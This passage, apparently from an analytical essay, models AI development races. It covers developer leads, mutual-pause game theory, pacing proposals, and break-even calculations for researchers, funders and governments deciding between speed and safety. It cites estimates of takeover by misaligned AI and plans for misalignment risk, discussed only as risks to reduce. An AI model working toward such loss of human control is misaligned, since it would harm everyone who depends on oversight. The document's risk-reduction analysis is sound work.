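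Rivals may also respond to better safety research by moving faster. In the same model, suppose each month of safety work teaches every company 25 per cent more. If the pace stayed the same, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But because capability research is now less dangerous, the companies do more of it, and the risk falls only to 66 per cent. A careful company whose methods spread to its rivals still does a lot of good in this model, though the faster pace cancels about a quarter of the gain.

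Publishing capability research also affects incentives differently from how it affects speed. If every company published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and Gan calculates that they would slow to the pace of the common rule. For this to work, companies would have to publish everything immediately. A delay gives the publisher a temporary lead, secret research restores the race, and foreign rivals can read what domestic companies publish. A company that publishes alone mostly helps its competitors go faster.

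In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) argues that the race will stop only if companies bear the cost of ruin, and works out how much private liability that would take. Liability works well for accidents a company can survive, but after extinction no court would be left to collect the money, so companies would have to pay beforehand, through insurance or a deposit.

### Spending a lead on safety

A company that is ahead can finish its system, hold it back and work on its safety until a rival is about to catch up. In Bostrom's scenario, safety work on a finished system at first removes risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, a company with a 15-week lead could reduce it to about 14.1 per cent. An eight-week lead would reduce it to 16.6 per cent, and a three-week lead to only 18.7 per cent.

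If the leader uses its whole lead this way, it launches when its rival would have launched. Making the leader ten days faster then moves ten days of work from the period before the system exists to the more useful period afterwards, without bringing the launch forward. For a company with an eight-week lead, that lowers the risk by about half a percentage point. Making the rival ten days faster raises the risk by slightly more than that, because the lead shrinks. If both companies become ten days faster, the lead stays the same and the launch comes ten days sooner. At Bostrom's slower rate for the earlier period, this raises the risk by only about 0.02 points.

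On these assumptions, the gap between the first two companies matters over twenty times as much as the date. This strengthens the case for helping a careful leader if no one else benefits, but weakens the case for founding a careful newcomer. A newcomer that cuts the usual lead from eight weeks to three raises the winner's risk by about 2.1 points. If it has a 30 per cent chance of arriving first, it would have to be seven points safer than the companies it displaces to offset that increase.

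Both calculations assume that the leader would stop. If there is only a one in four chance that it would, the harm from a shorter lead falls to about half a point, and the safety advantage the newcomer needs falls below two points. Anyone who thinks no current leader would use its lead to stop therefore has less reason to worry about new competitors.

A real company also has to guess how close its rivals are. A leader that thinks it is eight weeks ahead but could be only one week ahead may launch almost immediately if it is unwilling to risk losing. It might instead announce a pause and hope the rival pauses too, but the rival would then know it could catch up by continuing. Once the lead runs out, the rival's system is also a source of danger. The leader's safety work then helps only if the rival adopts the results or if the leader's own system can protect people from a dangerous one.

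### Do countries gain from racing?

Governments face the same choice on a larger scale, and a company's supporters often justify speed by pointing to China. Critics of a moratorium say each country would keep racing whatever the other did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim with a model of two states that each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to build superintelligence first. The model assumes that a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of it, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and that a winner that paused has no such risk.

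Let C be how bad a loss of control would be, measured against the benefit of winning safely. If the states are level, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, the formulas give three cases:

- If C is below 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state does best by pausing if the other pauses and racing if the other races.
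- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

In the middle case, two governments can want the same thing and still race because they don't trust each other. The thresholds fall if the winner has a smaller advantage over the loser. At 70 per cent of the full advantage, they are about 0.8 and 5.9.

A large lead creates a different problem, because the leader's caution can give a less careful rival a better chance of winning. Suppose one state would have a 95 per cent chance of winning if both behaved alike, and C is 2. The leader does best by pausing, while the state behind does best by racing, since this raises its chance of winning from 5 to 19 per cent.

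Most people would probably consider extinction more than 1.6 times as bad as coming second. On that view, the model implies that a mutual pause is in both countries' interests, and that the obstacle is either mistrust or governments' disbelief in the 15 per cent figure. Roussel and colleagues think belief in the danger is spreading, citing opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the founding of government AI safety institutes. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay, cites a February 2026 Pew poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly. This evidence doesn't show that a president or party leader would give up a lead.

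The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the kind of moratorium the paper examines. The model also ends when one state wins, but a losing state could carry on and build its own dangerous system. That would make pausing less attractive unless the winner could prevent it.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, is less hopeful about its own model. It expects incentives to favour faster development until countries can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks.

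Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that besides the risk of humans losing control of AI altogether, racing would expose the United States to two more familiar dangers. The country might lose the race, or the race might start a war. AI could help find an enemy's submarines and missile launchers, and a government that feared this might strike first in a crisis. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such a strike, but a mistaken fear could still start a war.

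Their most relevant point for developer choice is that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American effort to stay ahead could create the competitor it was meant to beat, just as starting a new company can. American restraint would do less good if they are wrong, though it might still lead American companies to spend longer on safety.

### Attempts to slow down together

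At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange. In their model, two firms advance a technology that becomes more dangerous as it improves. A firm that stops can't start again, but it keeps earning from what it has built. The danger ends only when both have stopped. Once the risk is high enough compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if the other does.

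If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop by a definite point, because either can stop first knowing that its rival will notice and follow. If the news takes time to arrive, each firm would prefer to stop second. With a long enough delay, they may never stop, in which case catastrophe is certain. With a short delay, they continue past the safe stopping point for about the length of the delay.

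Trust also matters, since some firms might never stop. If each firm thinks its rival is probably like that, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop immediately or race to the end, and with high trust they will very probably stop. Detecting a rival's pause faster doesn't always help, because it also tempts each firm to wait to see the other stop first. A real company can restart after a pause, so it gives up less by pausing first, but its pause is also less reassuring to its rival.

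In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Amodei followed with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Altman agreed with the aim and promised that OpenAI would take the same step.

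Meta was less enthusiastic. According to ETV Bharat, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security. Rendall and colleagues note that a month earlier he had stressed the importance of steps that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals."

The first step has gone furthest, and some outside evaluators were working inside OpenAI by the end of the year. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, evaluators at several companies could shorten the delay before each company learns that another has stopped, but only if they were allowed to tell competitors, or at least the public, what they see. Evaluators who may report only to a company's own board would improve its tests but would not reassure its rivals.

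The second step requires a limit on pace, and the White House Accord that six companies signed in September doesn't contain one. Gan expects the Accord's audits to lower the risk if they lead to more safety work, but not to slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster. A voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't hold, since each company would do better by breaking it. A binding rule could help even if it allowed a faster pace than the 69 months in the table. One that delayed the end of the period by at most a year would lower the risk from 75 per cent to 47.

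The third step had gone no further than the dialogue between the United States and China. The dialogue's channel for incident warnings could one day be used to report that a country had paused, but by December 2026 neither government had promised to pause if the other did.

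## Working the comparison through with numbers

Anyone who backs a careful developer hopes to gain more from a better leader than they lose from an earlier date. For small effects, the action changes the chance that humanity comes through by about

Δq × D − Δt × [rP − h(1 − P)].

The first term is the gain from a better leader, the leader shift times the developer gap. The second is the loss from the earlier date, the years of acceleration times the timing model's loss per year. A positive total means the action lowers existential risk.

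Setting the total to zero gives the leader shift needed to break even:

Δq = Δt × [rP − h(1 − P)] / D.

Suppose throughout, for illustration, that P is 20 per cent, h is 0.2 per cent a year and D is 5 percentage points. The table shows how much acceleration adds to existential risk, and the leader shift that would offset it, at two rates of safety progress.

| | r = 10% a year | r = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
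| Cost of one year's acceleration | 1.84 points | 0.04 points |
| Break-even Δq for one year | 37 points | 0.8 points |
| Break-even Δq for three months | 9.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Break-even Δq for one six-thousandth of a year | 0.006 points | 0.0001 points |

On the person-affecting view, each year of acceleration also brings a benefit worth up to about 0.75 points. If r is 10 per cent, this reduces the net harm from a year of acceleration to about 1.1 points and the break-even shift to 22 points. If r is 1 per cent, acceleration does more good than harm even if the leader stays the same.

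### A researcher joins a careful company

A count of conference authors implies that an average researcher brings advanced AI forward by a six-thousandth of a year, or about an hour and a half, for each year of work. If r is 10 per cent, this adds about three in a million to existential risk. To offset this, the researcher has to raise the careful company's chance of building advanced AI first by 0.006 percentage points.

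That looks achievable. In the earlier race between two evenly matched companies, where the gap could fall anywhere within a one-year range, the careful company wins half the time, so the researcher must make it three hours faster to bring the date forward by an hour and a half on average. Three hours out of a year is a leader shift of 0.033 points, more than five times the break-even. The job lowers existential risk by about 14 in a million at an r of 10 per cent, and by nearly 17 in a million at 1 per cent.

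A more productive researcher has a larger effect on both the date and who leads, so greater talent alone doesn't make a beneficial job harmful. But at an r of 10 per cent, the job does harm if the rival gains more than about 69 per cent of the speedup through leaks from published papers or departing staff. It also does harm, at either rate, if the runner-up for the post joins the rival and speeds it up instead.

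Respondents to 80,000 Hours' survey disagreed about jobs like this. One thought an engineer's effect on the date was usually small and easy to outweigh, for instance by helping the organisation do better safety research. In the example, if the company has a 30 per cent chance of arriving first, the researcher would offset all the harm from the earlier date by lowering that company's P by 0.001 points. Another respondent thought that hastening the destruction of everything completely outweighed such benefits. That conclusion requires a small D as well as a high P, because even with P at 90 per cent the job does slightly more good than harm. D would be small if no company could tell when its system was unsafe.

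The calculation also leaves out the researcher's other options. A third respondent pointed out that a talented person who chooses safety work over capabilities work both slows AI down and speeds up alignment. If the researcher could have had a good safety job, the capabilities job has to do more good than the safety job would have, and a gain of 14 in a million may not be enough.

### A funder makes a large grant

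Suppose a grant brings advanced AI forward by three months and raises the careful company's chance of arriving first by 5 percentage points. The change in who is likely to lead lowers existential risk by 5 per cent of 5 points, or 0.25 points. At an r of 10 per cent, arriving three months sooner adds 0.46 points, so the grant raises the risk by about 0.21 points overall. At an r of 1 per cent, it adds only 0.01 points, so the grant lowers the risk by 0.24 points.

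If the funder thinks both rates are equally likely, the expected gain from the grant is only about 0.015 points. Knowing r beforehand would be worth far more than the grant itself, because the funder would then make the grant only if r was 1 per cent, for an expected gain of 0.12 points.

Three months is a large speed-up for one funder to cause. In the debate under Christiano's post on RLHF, one participant guessed that raising total AI investment by 2 to 5 per cent would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks. If the effect scales linearly, a three-month speed-up would take an increase of roughly 30 per cent. A funder could achieve that only by prompting far more investment from others, as ChatGPT may have done. If the leader shift stays at 5 points and r is 10 per cent, the grant breaks even when it brings advanced AI forward by seven weeks.

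A leader shift of 5 points is small for a grant that saves three months. In the two-company race, it means the careful company became 3.3 months faster and its rival 2.7 months faster. The grant in this example therefore helps almost everyone in the field, perhaps because it attracts other investors. A grant that helped only the careful company would do much better.

### A government chooses between delay and oversight

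A government can change when advanced AI arrives, or how risky it is, without choosing which company builds it. Suppose it can either delay advanced AI by a year or introduce oversight that cuts P from 20 to 18 per cent whichever company leads. The delay raises the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe by 1.84 points if r is 10 per cent and by 0.04 points if r is 1 per cent. The oversight raises it by 2 points in both cases.

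At the higher rate, the delay and the oversight are worth nearly the same because a year of safety progress removes a tenth of the risk, as the oversight does. The delay is worth slightly less because it also exposes the world to another year of background hazard. At the lower rate, the oversight is worth fifty times as much as the delay.

Those 2 points assume that the oversight works. At an r of 10 per cent, the government should prefer the delay if it thinks the oversight has less than a 92 per cent chance of working. At an r of 1 per cent, the threshold is 2 per cent. If the two rates are equally likely, the threshold is 47 per cent. A delay can also fail, for example if companies move abroad or hoard chips until it ends.

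Under a fixed delay, the government knows roughly when advanced AI will arrive but not how safe it will be. Under a limit on risk, it knows how much danger it has allowed, if the risk estimates are right, but not how long companies will need to meet the limit. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project sets out several options, including a temporary pause and minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research. Its best guess at the ideal is a limit on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would set a maximum, for example a 1 per cent existential risk per month. The group calls this enormously high by the standards of aviation, where regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

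In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out when a government can keep a promise to limit both risk and delay. His scenario covers the same 18-month period as his model of racing companies, and the government allows 12 more months.

Without any new safety knowledge, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes about 17 months, which fits within the 30 available. But if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can meet both the danger limit and the 30-month deadline. A government that cannot rule this out has to decide in advance whether it would accept more delay or more danger.

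### Which estimate reverses the answer

The next table starts with r at 10 per cent and the other values as before, then changes one estimate at a time. The researcher's column assumes the two-company race with no leakage.

| Estimate changed | Researcher (beneficial at the start) | Funder (harmful at the start) | Government (oversight better at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, from 5 points | Harmful below 0.9 points | Beneficial above 9.2 points | No effect |
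| r, from 10% | Harmful above 51% | Beneficial below 5.8% | Delay better above 10.8% |
| P, from 20% | No reversal | Beneficial below 12% | Delay better above 22% |

D matters most for the researcher. A gap below 0.9 points is quite possible between the three leading companies, where the public evidence of any difference is weakest, so the researcher's case is less secure than a five-to-one margin suggests.

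For the funder, r matters most. At an r of 1 per cent, no value of P makes the grant harmful, though a D below 0.2 points would. At 10 per cent, lowering P seems to stop the grant being harmful, but only because D is held at 5 points while P falls. If safer technology also narrows the differences between companies, so that D is always a quarter of P, the grant remains harmful until P falls below about 4 per cent.

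The government's result at high values of P also depends on the assumption that oversight always removes 2 points of risk. If oversight instead removes a tenth of the risk, the government's result stays slightly better than the delay's at every value of P below 100 per cent.

Published estimates of P vary enough to affect the result. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 per cent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. If P is 75 per cent, as the AI Futures Project estimates, r is 10 per cent and D is 5 points, the funder's grant raises existential risk by 1.6 points.

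The evidence for r is even thinner, and 10 per cent may not be high. The AI Futures Project supposed, as an example, that its limit on risk could cut the 75 per cent to around 40. Gan treated the limit as equivalent to a 12-month pause and worked backwards to the productivity this would require. Each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3 per cent of all the later danger, or about 64 per cent over a year. This figure is derived from the group's own judgement, so it is not independent evidence for a high r. It also applies only to the period when AI is automating its own development, so it provides little evidence about the value of a year of research today.

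A government that chooses delay also needs to know r, because the best length of delay depends on it. In his model of people alive now, Bostrom finds that launching earlier is better when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. This is because fast progress soon leaves little risk to remove, while slow progress removes too little to justify waiting. The minimal timing model shows the same pattern on the impersonal view. The best delay rises from about 8 years at an r of 50 per cent to 39 years at 2 per cent, then falls to 18 years at 1 per cent.

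### Where the formula fails

The formula treats every year as equally useful, which is accurate enough for short periods. With r at 10 per cent, the error for a single year is about a tenth of a point. For a ten-year delay, the formula gives a gain of 18.4 points, but the full timing model gives only 10.8, because each year removes a tenth of the risk that remains, and that risk keeps shrinking. The formula also understates the harm from a large acceleration. Bringing advanced AI forward by five years raises the risk by 12.3 points in the full model and 9.2 in the formula.

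It also assumes that safety progresses at the same rate whoever leads. Suppose the careful company's risk is 17.5 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, while its equally likely rival's is 22.5 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year. The average P is still 20 per cent and D is 5 percentage points, but after a year's delay D has grown to 6.5. Because delay reduces risk more when the careful company leads, an action that changes both the timing and the likely leader has an additional effect that neither term includes.

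In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) treats the risk as depending largely on how much time the leading developer has and how much political support there is for using it. With strong international cooperation, developers have ten years for safety work. A leading company acting alone has a lead of two to nine months, and in a worse case a small team inside a company has only limited computing power. His estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7 to 75 per cent across these situations. If he is roughly right, political conditions could change P by far more than the 5-point difference assumed between companies.

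Racing companies can also offset part of the safety gain from regulation by going faster. Suppose a regulator makes each of the three companies in Gan's model spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent. The model's formulas imply that the risk would fall from 75 to about 46 per cent if the companies kept the same pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 53.6 per cent. If the government's oversight lost a quarter of its effect, roughly the share lost here, it would be worth 1.5 points instead of 2, and at an r of 10 per cent the year's delay would be better.

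Rivals' reactions can also change the sign of the funder's result. A grant that made everyone race a little harder, raising P from 20 to 20.24 per cent, would cancel the whole gain at an r of 1 per cent. The effect can go either way, depending on the number of firms, as in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. A funder therefore can't estimate the two terms separately and add them.

Finally, the formula counts only catastrophe and survival, although some survivable futures are much better than others. Suppose the careful company would be more likely to avoid an accident but would leave the world permanently 6 per cent worse, perhaps by keeping too much power for itself. With an 80 per cent chance of survival, a leader shift of 5 points then lowers the expected value of the future by 0.05 × 0.8 × 6, or 0.24 points, which equals the funder's entire gain at the lower rate of safety progress.

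### Common errors

Some people measure the harm of speeding up AI by a year as the value of that year alone, which is less than a billionth of the value of the future, and leave out the effect on risk. You can recognise this mistake because the estimated harm stays the same whatever r is. When r is 10 per cent, this method underestimates the harm of the funder's three-month speed-up by a factor of at least 18 million.

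Another mistake is to compare an entire industry's choice of leader with one person's effect on the date. An engineer might reason that a careful winner lowers the risk by 5 points, while the speedup from their own work adds only three in a million, so the leader matters 16,000 times as much. But the engineer does not choose the winner. Their own effect on who wins lowers the risk by only 17 in a million, about five times what their speedup adds. The signs of this mistake are a missing Δq or two effects that belong to different actors. A critic can make the reverse mistake by blaming one employee for years of acceleration that the whole industry caused.

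A developer's caution can change, so it is a mistake to use this year's safety ratings to estimate D for a system that may be five years away. If the developer's advantage is as fragile as the board member's influence in the earlier example, a D of 5 points shrinks to an expected 1.6 by then, and the funder's gain from the leader falls from 0.25 points to 0.08. A researcher's own caution can fade as well. One respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey would not be surprised if someone joined OpenAI or DeepMind to gain skills, made friends there and came to think the danger overblown, without hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. The respondent advised anyone taking such a job to keep friends who worry about AI risk.

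A safety gain can be counted twice when rivals copy it. Suppose a careful company invents a test that lowers its own risk by 2 points, which raises D from 5 points to 7. If its rivals adopt the test, everyone becomes 2 points safer and D returns to 5. A supporter who credits the company with both the safer industry and the wider gap has counted the same test twice. The government makes a similar mistake if it adds 1.84 points for a year's delay to 2 points for oversight. Once oversight has cut P to 18 per cent, a year's delay has less risk to reduce, so the two policies together are worth about 3.6 points. Gains that add up to more than the original risk are a sign of this kind of error.

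The last mistake is to assume that a year now is worth as much as a year later, for example by using the same value per month for today's research and for a pause with a nearly finished system. The AI Futures Project thinks time late in the transition is much more valuable, because the danger of moving too fast is greater then and the AI systems are capable enough to help with alignment and governance. In Gan's model of a single developer, an early month is usually worth more, because what researchers learn then protects every later system. In that model, an ordinary pause that begins after month 15.9 of the 18 raises the risk, because the existing system is already dangerous and little of the danger is still to come.

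The disagreement depends on how much AI improves safety research and how much early knowledge still applies to later systems. Gan tests a 12-month pause in which the developer moves its research computing power to safety. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end but early knowledge keeps its value, the best time to pause is still the beginning. If half the early knowledge also becomes useless, the best time moves to month 9.2, and the pause cuts the risk from 75 per cent to 27 per cent rather than to 30.

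Either way, a month in this period can be worth far more than a month today. If P is 20 per cent, the scenario's productivity makes a one-month pause at the start worth about 1.5 points, ten times the value of a month when r is 10 per cent. The funder's grant could therefore make up its loss of 0.21 points by giving the careful company about nine more days to pause then, assuming that the company has an even chance of leading and would use the extra days.
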